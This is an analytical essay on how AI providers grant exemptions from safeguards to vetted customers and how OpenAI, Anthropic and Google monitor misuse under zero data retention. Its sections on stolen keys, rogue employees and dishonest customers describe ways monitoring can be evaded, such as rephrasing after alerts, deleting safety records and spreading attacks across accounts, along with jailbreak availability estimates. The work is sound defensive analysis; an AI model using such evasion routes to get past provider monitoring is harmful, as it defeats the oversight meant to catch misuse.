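Both companies do make access depend on continued account security. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if the user no longer has one registered or turns off the account's advanced security setting. The user must then verify their identity again and may not be reapproved. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys even for Defense Access. Under a seven-day limit, the extortionists who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks would have needed to steal at least two more.

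These measures end access for a thief or a careless user, but a customer with good security keeps its exemption even after it no longer needs it. When approving an exemption, a provider could set it to expire when the project is due to end, and require the customer to confirm the purpose and the list of users before renewal.

### Biology programmes

In biology, OpenAI separates access to its general models from access to specialised ones. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits an organisation's use of the general models to the research in its approved application. The organisation must tell OpenAI if anything in the application changes, name a person responsible for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Having to report any changes partly makes up for the lack of an expiry date, but it depends on the customer to notice them and report them honestly.

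OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the specialised models, which also have two tiers. The Discovery tier supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and the Research tier supports frontier work. Customers need separate approval for each tier and for API access, and neither tier includes zero data retention. As with Daybreak, customers can't offer the models to outside users.

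OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research gives access to the more capable models. This is probably because Research customers go through a more demanding review. If so, OpenAI is partly relying on vetting instead of monitoring, and one mistaken Research approval would both give a customer stronger models and make OpenAI less likely to catch misuse.

An earlier scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. OpenAI gives them more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons and closely monitors their use.

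According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. Security professionals can use the same model through a separate Cyber Verification Program. Approval under one program does not remove the safeguards that matter for the other program's subject.

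### Granting access by topic

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes dividing access more finely, by the kind of knowledge in an answer. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to modify a virus to evade the immune system, and its wording doesn't reveal which.

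In Wybitul's framework, the provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories with experts' help and sets a verification requirement for each. Basic biology stays open to everyone, but a user might need to show identification for moderate-risk laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest topics. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credentials. If the classification is uncertain, the provider can log the exchange in more detail or review the answer before releasing it.

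This approach should make it harder to break a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, since the attacker would need credentials for the sensitive pieces. It also avoids treating "biology" as a single exemption. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most of that burden would fall on biologists, however, so the average across all users understates how much it would affect them. Nobody has yet shown that a classifier can reliably sort answers into these risk categories.

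Wybitul expects an identity check to cost less than $2 per user and to serve mainly as a deterrent and an audit trail for investigations. Under zero data retention, that trail would contain little beyond the customer's identity.

### Separate forms with the same evidence

Requiring a separate application for each of three exemptions gives little extra protection if the same reviewer relies on the same documents for all of them. Suppose a dishonest applicant has a 10% chance of fooling one reviewer. If three reviewers examine different evidence and make their mistakes independently, the chance of getting all three exemptions is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one reviewer approves all three applications based on the same company registration and security certificate, the chance is still 10%.

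Partial reliance on an earlier decision also does a lot of damage. Suppose the second and third reviewers each have a 50% chance of simply accepting the first reviewer's conclusion, and otherwise make a fresh decision. Once the applicant has fooled the first reviewer, the chance of fooling each later one is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55.

The chance of getting all three exemptions is then 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3%, which is 30 times the chance with independent reviews.

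The provider doesn't need to repeat the identity check to avoid this. A company's registration number is the same on every form, and checking it three times mostly wastes time. The reviewers need different evidence about the purpose of each exemption:

| Exemption | Question for the reviewer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced refusals or filtering | Which permitted work does the safeguard block? | Blocked requests, written permission for the tests, names of the testers |
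| Fine-tuning access | Why can't a standard model do the work? | The training file and results from a standard model |
| No retention | Which data may the provider not keep? | The relevant law or contract and a description of the data |

A customer may have a strong case for one exemption and a weak case for another. For example, a bank's duty of confidentiality is good evidence that it needs no-retention terms, but it is no evidence that the bank needs to write exploits.

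Each reviewer should still see which other exemptions the customer holds and which projects they apply to. Separate review also doesn't protect against stolen keys if all three exemptions apply to one project.

### Delay, exclusion and mistakes

Delay is probably the most obvious drawback for customers. A team in the middle of a cyberattack can't wait two weeks for Red Team Access. Customers therefore have a reason to apply in advance for every exemption they might need, which would defeat much of the purpose of granting them separately. Anthropic reduces this pressure by giving applicants a lower level of access, if they qualify, while it considers the higher one. A provider could also approve an emergency exemption in advance, leave it switched off, and make it expire a few days after the customer activates it.

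Repeated vetting takes time for both providers and customers. OpenAI lets an organisation apply for Daybreak once for both the API and its ChatGPT and Codex products, although administrators still configure them separately. Anthropic makes a company apply separately for each of its organisations. This could be tedious for a group with many subsidiaries, but a single check could miss differences in their staff and security.

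Small teams have more trouble producing the evidence. An established penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from client work. A skilled tester working alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Location can also exclude people. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. Wybitul suggests manual approval as an interim measure for legitimate researchers who can't get the usual certificates. This would help, but it would give reviewers more discretion and take more of their time.

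Every extra setting is also something an administrator can get wrong. OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak cover projects with the wrong tier, keys from an old project, and previous access that nobody has removed. With GPT-Rosalind, a user whose access is turned off in one role still has it if another role grants it. The provider can make mistakes too. OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process, removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, and told them to apply again.

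Configuration mistakes do less harm when they leave the safeguards on. Under OpenAI's rule against using the default project, traffic keeps its safeguards if an administrator does nothing. The overlapping roles in GPT-Rosalind make mistakes riskier, because one forgotten role is enough to keep access open.

### A bank asks for three exemptions

Suppose a bank's team of 12 penetration testers asks a provider for reduced refusals, fine-tuning access and no data retention for one project. The bank and the provider are hypothetical, but the steps draw on Daybreak and Anthropic's programme.

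The provider first asks what each exemption is for. The testers want reduced refusals so they can write working exploits against a test copy of the bank's mobile app. They want a fine-tuned model to put their findings into the bank's report format. They want no retention because they also use the model to read incident logs, which contain customers' names and account numbers. Only the first of these three tasks needs reduced refusals.

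The provider checks the bank's identity once. It confirms that the applicant has authority to apply, gets the names of the testers and their manager, and asks who at the bank authorises each test. Under Anthropic's levels, this team would probably need Red Team Access. It might need Specialized Access if it were testing the systems that transfer money between banks, but it wouldn't qualify just because it works for a bank.

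A different reviewer then considers each purpose. The security reviewer looks at examples of blocked requests and agrees that the work needs exploits. The fine-tuning reviewer finds attack code in the old reports in the training file and asks the bank to remove it, since the model only has to learn the reports' format. The data reviewer accepts that the provider shouldn't keep the incident logs, but sees no reason to extend that exemption to the test copy of the app, which contains only invented customers.

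The provider approves all three exemptions, on separate projects:

| Project | Exemption | Safeguards that remain | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit testing | Reduced refusals on security topics, for the 12 testers | Filters on other topics, stored traffic and monitoring | Six months |
| Report writing | One fine-tuned model | Filters, stored traffic and monitoring | When the bank retrains the model |
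| Incident logs | No retention | Refusal training and filters | Yearly review |

The exemption for exploit testing is off by default. The bank's administrator turns it on for that project, and testers select it only for requests that need it.

The miss rates in the earlier hypothetical example give a rough idea of how much separation helps. Assume, pessimistically, that reduced refusals remove both refusal training and classifiers for security topics, and that fine-tuning removes refusal training completely. With all three exemptions on one project, a harmful attempt with a stolen key would always succeed. On separate projects, it would succeed 30% of the time with the exploit-testing key, 1.5% with the report-writing key and 1% with the incident-log key. A thief who could choose would take the exploit-testing key, so separation might cut their chance of success only by a factor of about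 three. It would help much more if the thief had only one of the other keys.

The bank might object that some flaws appear only in the live app, where testing would expose real customers' data. The security reviewer could then agree that the exploits are necessary, and the data reviewer could agree that retaining the data is unacceptable. But together the two exemptions would leave little protection on that project. The provider could ask for a more realistic test copy, or for monitoring that doesn't require it to keep the data. If neither is possible, it can refuse to waive data retention for exploit testing and leave the other approvals in place.

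If a key for the exploit-testing project appears in public code, the provider can cancel the key and switch off reduced refusals while it investigates. The bank's analysts can keep reading incident logs and writing reports.

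## Monitoring misuse when the provider may not keep customer data

When a project has no-retention terms, as the bank's incident logs do, the model's refusal training and the filters still apply, but the provider can no longer review past traffic. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each introduced a way to look for misuse that develops slowly, without storing customers' text in the usual way. The three designs differ most in who learns of possible misuse.

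### What zero data retention removes and what it leaves

OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention assess each exchange separately, and that some serious risks may show only across several exchanges.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. She was speaking in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they could point to a planned cyberattack.

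A hypothetical calculation shows how much more a provider can learn from a user's questions together than from each one alone. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to ask each of ten questions. A user who asks one of these questions has about a 0.03% chance of being an attacker. The chance rises to 2.4% after five questions and 86% after all ten. A classifier that assesses each question separately can never put the chance above 0.03%, and no provider could block everyone at that level. The calculation is too optimistic because it treats each question as independent evidence, when an honest penetration tester may well ask all ten.

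Being unable to keep customer data hinders misuse monitoring less within a single conversation. Many applications resend the earlier messages with each request, so a classifier can read them again. But a user can clear that history by starting a new conversation.

ZDR also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat or session. Investigators therefore have some evidence about ZDR customers, but only from exchanges that looked suspicious on their own, so the ordinary-looking questions in Houze's example would not be kept.

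Some features fall outside ZDR because they can't work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, and it generally lets ZDR customers use these features. OpenAI excludes fine-tuning jobs from ZDR, so it keeps records of the training even if the project's ordinary requests leave none. But the endpoints that customers normally use to call a fine-tuned model are eligible for ZDR, so a customer could apparently fine-tune a model and then misuse it without OpenAI retaining the requests or outputs.

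Providers can also keep usage records that contain no customer text. They can use these records to notice a sudden surge in requests, but not to tell what anyone asked.

### Why customers want the provider to keep nothing

If a provider doesn't keep customer data, nobody can steal, leak or subpoena it from the provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives the example of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which compelled the company to produce 20 million chats from users who had no say in the dispute. A provider that deletes its stored data every 30 days exposes less, but it still holds recent confidential work from many companies in one place.

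Customers such as law firms also have duties of confidentiality, which they can't set aside to address an AI supplier's concerns about hackers. Storing data with an outside vendor takes a lot of work even where the law permits it. Companies told Anthropic that adding another vendor that holds their data meant notifying all their customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits.

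Willing reports that regulated firms couldn't adopt the Anthropic models that require data retention, because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This overstates the law, since the GDPR covers only personal data and allows companies to keep it for a justified purpose and a limited time. But each firm still has to justify keeping the data, and a cautious legal department may reasonably decide that a new model isn't worth the trouble.

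The burden of retention falls almost entirely on honest customers, and the benefit is uncertain. A few months before it introduced the 30-day rule, Anthropic found that offline monitoring for biological and chemical threats gave it too little to act on. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic also acknowledged that retention could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. If sensitive customers move to a provider that monitors less, the rule protects one company's models but does little for everyone else.

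Some regulated customers may not need full ZDR, however. For US health data, Anthropic offers terms based on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, and tells customers they don't also need ZDR. OpenAI lets healthcare customers with the right contract process patient records under either of two retention arrangements. A reviewer should therefore ask what the customer's rules forbid. The customer needs full ZDR only if they forbid any stored copy. Storage in the customer's own account can satisfy a rule against outside storage, and automated review can satisfy a rule against outside readers.

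### How the rules changed during 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and pose a higher risk if misused. The rule covers every cloud platform that offers these models, but older Claude models kept their existing terms.

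By default, no Anthropic employee can read the text. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, although on Microsoft's cloud they needed a separate subscription. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Fable 5 from an organisation or workspace without the required retention. This is a good default because customers who forget to turn on retention can't use the model, rather than using it without the monitoring.

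OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it was already testing with early customers. It promised a wider rollout and a technical white paper in September.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). More than 100 customers helped develop it, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Anthropic granted eligible customers ZDR in the meantime, but only for their own internal applications. In the August risk report, it had called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, but within a month it was waiving retention for some customers. It still applies real-time classifiers and enforcement to these customers and can withdraw the arrangement, but it has no stored traffic from them to compare.

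OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an analysis by the AI consultancy Convective. The white paper has also been published, and OpenAI's documentation cites its appendix. By late November, OpenAI listed PSP as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

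Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to its list of covered models on 9 November and extended the temporary ZDR arrangement to Fable 5.2. As of December, its API documentation lists EFS as an available arrangement beside ordinary ZDR, now called "Legacy ZDR". Its support pages still describe a phased rollout that has not yet reached general availability. Some Anthropic customers therefore have the new monitoring, while others still have ZDR without any replacement monitoring.

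### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

For a customer with ZDR, PSP works roughly as follows. Convective's summary of OpenAI's setup guide supplies most of the detail on storage.

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Microsoft and agrees not to delete safety records early.
2. The model answers requests as usual. A safety classifier refers some exchanges for storage, and a sampling rule selects others.
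3. The system encrypts each selected prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where each record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to take enforcement action. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the text.

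If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. The review software still has to read the text, so the customer presumably lets that software use its key, while OpenAI's employees still can't open the record.

The second step limits what PSP can find. Ordinary-looking questions are stored only if the classifier refers them or the sampling rule selects them. Suppose the rule selects 10% of exchanges at random. If an attacker's plan shows up in two particular questions and the classifier refers neither, both will be stored only 1% of the time. In a longer project with one exchange in each of 40 sessions, at least two would be stored about 92% of the time, though not necessarily the two that matter most. An auditor should ask OpenAI for the sampling rate and the score at which the classifier refers an exchange. If that score is low, the sampling rate could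 matter much less.

OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after notifying the customer in writing, and use Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. Under Private Retention, it keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reads them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have employees read it. These options let OpenAI act on an alert without closing the account, but the written notice also warns a dishonest customer.

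In August, OpenAI said that customers would hold the encryption keys if it stored their text for PSP. Its documentation for Private Retention promises encryption but doesn't specify who holds the keys, so a customer should confirm who does.

One of OpenAI's data storage rules weakens ordinary monitoring as a side effect. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Japan, Canada or several other places outside the United States must have either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which keep their text out of the monitoring logs. In Europe, Private Retention and Safety Retention also qualify. A company that cares only about where its data is stored may therefore get a monitoring exemption it never wanted. Data location should have its own row in an auditor's table.

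### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS has three parts that customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. Knowing that a customer "has EFS" is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic's staff can read its flagged traffic.

With customer-owned storage, the monitoring data, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, goes to the customer's own Amazon, Microsoft or Google account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide whether the problem is real. If the customer has turned on fully automated review, nobody at Anthropic needs to read the text.

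A customer that manages its own key can also see when Anthropic uses it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* explains that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The log would show that the key was in use, but not the result of the software's analysis of the text.

OpenAI receives a summary of the flag, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does too. If Anthropic doesn't receive one, it relies on customers to report misuse that only the pattern monitoring has found. Anthropic doesn't exempt EFS customers from its rule that it may keep flagged content for up to two years. A bank that chose EFS to keep its text in-house should ask what happens when a real-time classifier flags an exchange.

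Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The customer also has to investigate the alerts, and Help Net Security points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff a queue for them. Customers who turn on fully automated review can't submit batch jobs or run agents hosted by Anthropic.

In the announcement quoted by Willing, Anthropic says EFS gives "complete" privacy, equal to that of a zero-retention policy (ZDR). This is reasonable if the concern is Anthropic's staff or servers. But The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. That record didn't exist under ZDR, and a thief could steal it from the customer or a court could demand it. The same is true of PSP.

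### Google's logs in the customer's environment

Google Cloud uses a third design for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), its model for security work. Google may log prompts and answers, and stores the logs in the customer's Google Cloud environment for up to 30 days. Google's software breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make texts easier to compare, and analyses patterns of use.

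Google employees are allowed to read prompts that its classifiers flag if the customer is on Google's standard online terms, but not if the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement. Google describes the logs it keeps under that agreement as meeting zero-data-retention standards. Keeping these logs is stricter than Google's treatment of ordinary Gemini models, for which the same agreement removes prompt logging.

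Customers can't encrypt these logs with their own keys, so the privacy of a master-agreement customer depends more on Google keeping to its contract than on a technical barrier. Google also doesn't explain who receives an alert about such a customer, or what its employees could do with the alert when they have no right to read the prompts.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, for how long, and how it uses the data. An auditor comparing the designs as safeguards also needs to know who gets the alerts and who can act on them.

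| | Anthropic, 30-day retention | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Anthropic, EFS with all options on | Google, Argon under a Master Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's Google Cloud environment |
| Text stored | All prompts and answers | Referred and sampled exchanges | Data for a rolling window of traffic | Prompts and answers |
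| Customer can hold a key | Yes, if eligible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider's staff can read it | Yes, if flagged | No, unless the customer shares it | No, for pattern monitoring | No |
| Recipient of alerts | Anthropic | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer; unclear whether Anthropic also does | Unclear |
| Can suspend access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Presumably Google |

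### Retention as a condition of reduced filtering

Providers increasingly require some form of monitoring for customers who have fewer filters. For example, Google's stricter monitoring terms don't cover ordinary use of Claude Opus 4.7 or later through its cloud, but they apply when a customer turns on Anthropic's cyber programme for the same model. Google then logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. A project can be exempt only if the model's developer approves zero data retention (ZDR) for it.

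Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a larger exception to its retention rule. An organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models, the most capable ones, can use any model in the programme for internal work with zero data retention (ZDR). Products built for outside customers must still keep retention on.

This exception probably includes customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement. Until they move to EFS, they can have eased cyber safeguards with no comparison of their requests over time. In the hypothetical miss-rate example, a harmful attempt on an account without classifiers succeeds 6% of the time if monitoring still works and 20% if it doesn't. The real difference may be smaller, because the cyber programme vets its members and eases its safeguards rather than removing them. Anthropic could have avoided this gap by requiring customers to have EFS before they joined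 the programme, as it does for those on Amazon Bedrock.

OpenAI applies a tighter rule to GPT-6 Cyber. It tells customers whose approved projects use ZDR to check that PSP is set up, since requests may otherwise fail. These customers can have both reduced refusals and no ordinary retention, but they have to accept PSP as a compensating control. OpenAI doesn't mention the same condition for its ordinary models with Daybreak switched on, so an auditor should mark monitoring for those models as "unknown" when the project has ZDR.

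### A stolen key

When a thief uses a customer's key, both the customer and the provider want to stop the misuse. Sending alerts to the customer works well here because its security team can find out whether an employee made the requests. Under EFS or PSP, the team can investigate in its own systems, while a reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI would have to guess what the customer's normal work looks like.

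The customer may respond to an alert too slowly. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, a thief can keep using the key all weekend. OpenAI could act on the category and severity alone, without waiting for the customer. For EFS, the customer and Anthropic could agree in advance that a severe alert automatically suspends the key. Neither approach requires anyone at the provider to read the text.

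A thief who has only an API key can't normally reach the customer's storage, but one who has taken over the customer's cloud account might delete the safety records or intercept the alerts. The customer should therefore keep those records in a separate account from its API keys.

Monitoring is harder when one attacker uses keys from several companies, as the French-speaking hacktivist did, because each company's storage would hold only part of the campaign. Anthropic argued for retention partly so it could compare traffic across accounts, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether EFS can compare different customers' data. If it can't, each company would have to spot the attack from its own data alone. An auditor should ask OpenAI the same question about PSP.

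### A rogue employee

An honest company is also well placed to catch an employee who misuses its access, because it knows who should be testing which systems, and many large companies already monitor staff for such risks. Even when the provider keeps customer data as usual, its reviewer might see a competent request for attack code and be unable to tell that the employee who sent it works in accounting.

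This fails if the rogue employee runs the alert queue or administers the storage. The company should give those jobs to people who don't use the exempt model. Google's design has a particular weakness when the customer has a master agreement. The logs are in the customer's environment and Google's employees can't review them, so if Google's alerts don't reach the customer, there may be nobody to act on those alerts.

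A small firm may have one person who writes the prompts, manages the cloud account and answers the alerts. If that person misuses the model, customer-controlled monitoring offers little more protection than it would against a dishonest company.

### A dishonest customer

Customer-controlled monitoring is least effective when the whole organisation is dishonest, because the customer receives the alerts and can ignore them. The customer can also learn from the alerts which requests triggered them and rephrase later ones.

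A dishonest customer might also delete the records or stop the review software from using its key. With PSP, OpenAI's index should reveal missing records. Under any of these designs, a provider should cut off access to the less restricted model if its monitoring stops working, even if the cause is an innocent configuration error.

Even with intact records, a provider that sees only each flag's category and severity has trouble telling honest customers from dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 customers have no-retention terms and ten of them are dishonest. Monitoring flags eight of the ten and 1% of the honest customers, about 100 companies. If the provider's reviewers could read the text, they could probably clear most of the honest ones quickly. Without it, they have to ask all 108 for an explanation, and the eight can claim they were testing their own systems. Refusing to share any text would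 be only somewhat suspicious, because an honest bank that chose these terms for confidentiality might refuse too.

Against this threat, ordinary retention with human review is the best of the four arrangements. PSP comes next because OpenAI gets a signal that the customer can't suppress and can move the customer to Safety Retention. EFS would be similar if Anthropic also receives a signal, and clearly weaker if it doesn't. For Google's master-agreement customers, the outcome depends on what Google can do with an automated alert. Until that is clearer, a provider that reduces filtering should rely on customer-controlled alerts only where its vetting makes it very unlikely that the organisation is dishonest.

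### What customers and auditors have to take on trust

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical detail wasn't yet public. The white paper gives outsiders a design to examine, but they also need evidence that the software OpenAI runs matches it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the approach entirely feasible and verification the difficult part. Gogia also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, so customers should ask what it retains.

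Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, describes some of the available tools in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. In confidential computing, the processor isolates a running program so that the machine's operator can't read its data. Remote attestation adds a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. Together they could let a customer check that only the review software has access to its text, which is a stronger assurance than a promise in a contract. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the provider needs to change its detection software as attackers adapt, and each change gives customers a new program to check.

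Attestation also helps outsiders only if they can inspect the program it identifies. *OpenPcc* (2026) found that the privacy claims for Google's Private AI Compute, a related system for running models on private data, were hard to verify because Google had released neither the source code nor a finished program for inspection. Anthropic's white paper on a similar approach gave only a high-level overview. Both approaches are separate from the 2026 monitoring systems, but a customer considering PSP or EFS should ask whether an independent expert can examine the review software.

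## Deciding whether one status may remove more than one layer

A provider also needs a policy on how many safeguards one approval can remove, whichever monitoring system it adopts. The simplest option is the one-layer rule, under which no single customer status may remove more than one safeguard layer. This rule would have prohibited Google's 2025 billing terms, under which a customer who switched to monthly invoices could turn off the filter and was also exempt from prompt logging.

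The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail on different attempts.
2. A status that removes several layers makes them fail together for everyone who holds it.
3. Vetting is fallible, and thieves can steal an honest customer's key.
4. A provider can grant exemptions separately at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, a provider that bundles exemptions is taking a risk it could have avoided cheaply.

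### Testing the premises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, relied on the first premise, since it called for each layer to catch attempts that get past earlier ones. But layers can overlap a good deal and still be useful. If monitoring catches only half the attempts that get past the classifiers, it still halves the number that succeed. If every attempt that gets past the classifiers would also get past the model's refusals, however, then removing the refusals does no harm as long as the classifiers stay on. So losing two layers isn't always much worse than losing one.

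The premise about shared failure is plainly true when a status removes layers automatically. But many statuses only make a customer eligible to apply for exemptions. Microsoft's managed customers must fill in a separate form for each exemption, so Microsoft complies with the one-layer rule even though some customers may end up with neither guardrails nor human review.

A provider can also comply by weakening its defaults. Google now leaves the filter off for everyone on its newer Gemini models, so its Cloud Master Agreement removes only one layer, prompt logging, and passes the test. A customer with that agreement can still lack the same two safeguards as an invoiced customer did in 2025. An auditor should therefore count the layers that remain on a project after all defaults and approvals, not only those that a status removes.

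The thefts and contractor problems of 2026 are good evidence that vetting is fallible. Some vetting is much better than the rest, so a provider that knows a customer very well can justify removing more safeguards, but providers have trouble judging how good their vetting is. Honest applicants will complain if they are wrongly rejected, but a dishonest applicant who is wrongly accepted will keep quiet, and the provider may never learn of the mistake if it has also stopped monitoring.

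Whether exemptions can be granted separately depends on which ones a customer wants. OpenAI already approves trusted access and zero data retention separately, which makes sense because a customer needs them for different reasons. Separate approvals to relax refusals and classifiers on the same topic are less useful, because two reviewers would ask the same question and get the same answer. Anthropic's cyber programme, which seems to relax both with one approval, would break the one-layer rule but isn't obviously unreasonable.

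### Objections from practice

A rule that lets a status remove only one layer ignores how much protection each layer provides. In the earlier hypothetical example, a harmful attempt succeeds 6% of the time on an account without classifiers and 5% of the time on an account without refusals or monitoring. The rule permits the first account and forbids the second, although the second is slightly safer.

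Fine-tuning access is an even clearer case. It counts as one exemption, but in a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic grouped unmoderated fine-tuning by untrusted users with publicly releasing a model's weights. The company wrote that in either case it might be difficult or impossible for the model to pass the required safety tests.

A provider could weight the layers instead of counting them, but it would need each layer's miss rate, which it probably doesn't have. Counting is crude, but an auditor can check the count without estimating anything, and a sales team can't argue it down. I expect those advantages to matter most in ordinary cases, where nobody will do a long analysis.

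Some legitimate work needs two exemptions at once. For example, a hospital's security team may have to analyse attack code in logs that contain patient records. Splitting the work across projects, as the hypothetical bank did, solves many of these cases but not all. If the rule has no exceptions, staff will be tempted to get around it by creating a second status for the same customer. An explicit exception with a named approver and an end date is easier to audit than that workaround.

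A provider can also technically satisfy the rule by running two approvals on the same documents, but this barely lowers a dishonest applicant's chance of success. To guard against this, the reviewer of the second exemption can ask whether their evidence would have shown that the first approval was a mistake. A phone call to the hospital's privacy officer might show this, but a company registration wouldn't.

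Finally, strict rules may push customers towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't filter or monitor a downloaded model, and users can train it not to refuse requests. But attackers who find open-weight models good enough can already use them, whatever rules hosted providers follow. The one-layer rule only limits misuse of the extra ability that hosted models have, so it becomes less useful as open models catch up. When honest customers leave, the provider loses business and the customers may lose a better tool for defence, which would weaken computer security.

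Customers can also move to a less strict hosted provider. Anthropic has faced a larger version of this problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A one-layer rule would likewise work better as an industry standard than as one company's policy.

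### Compensating controls of equal strength

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards. It didn't limit how many layers the company could remove, but it required Anthropic to "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". This requirement handles layers of different strength better than a cap on the number of layers would, because removing a strong layer requires a strong replacement.

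The difficulty is showing that two sets of controls are equivalent. Suppose vetting is the only replacement. As before, m and e are the chances that a harmful attempt succeeds on an ordinary and an exempt account, and an exempt account is k times as likely to carry one. The exempt account is no riskier than an ordinary one if

k × e ≤ m, or k ≤ m/e.

With the earlier hypothetical miss rates, vetting has to achieve the following:

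| Layers removed | Highest acceptable k | Harmful attempts per exempt account, compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.3 | About a third |
| Refusals | 0.2 | A fifth |
| Classifiers | 0.05 | A twentieth |
| Classifiers and monitoring | 0.015 | About 1/67 |
| Refusals and classifiers | 0.01 | A hundredth |
| All three | 0.003 | About 1/333 |

Vetting that makes customers ten times safer than average would not be enough to replace even just the classifiers. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024, which described vetting as the only control that would compensate for the removed safeguards. Under that plan, Anthropic would judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. The 2025 policy suggested combining vetting with other controls, some of which are lost under zero data retention.

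In another 2025 estimate, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole subject to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone relying on public jailbreaks could therefore get past the classifiers on up to 10–20% of days, while an exempt user never faces them. By this rough measure, the exemption increases exposure at least fivefold. The gap may be larger, since jailbreaks often make answers worse, or smaller now that automated attacks have improved.

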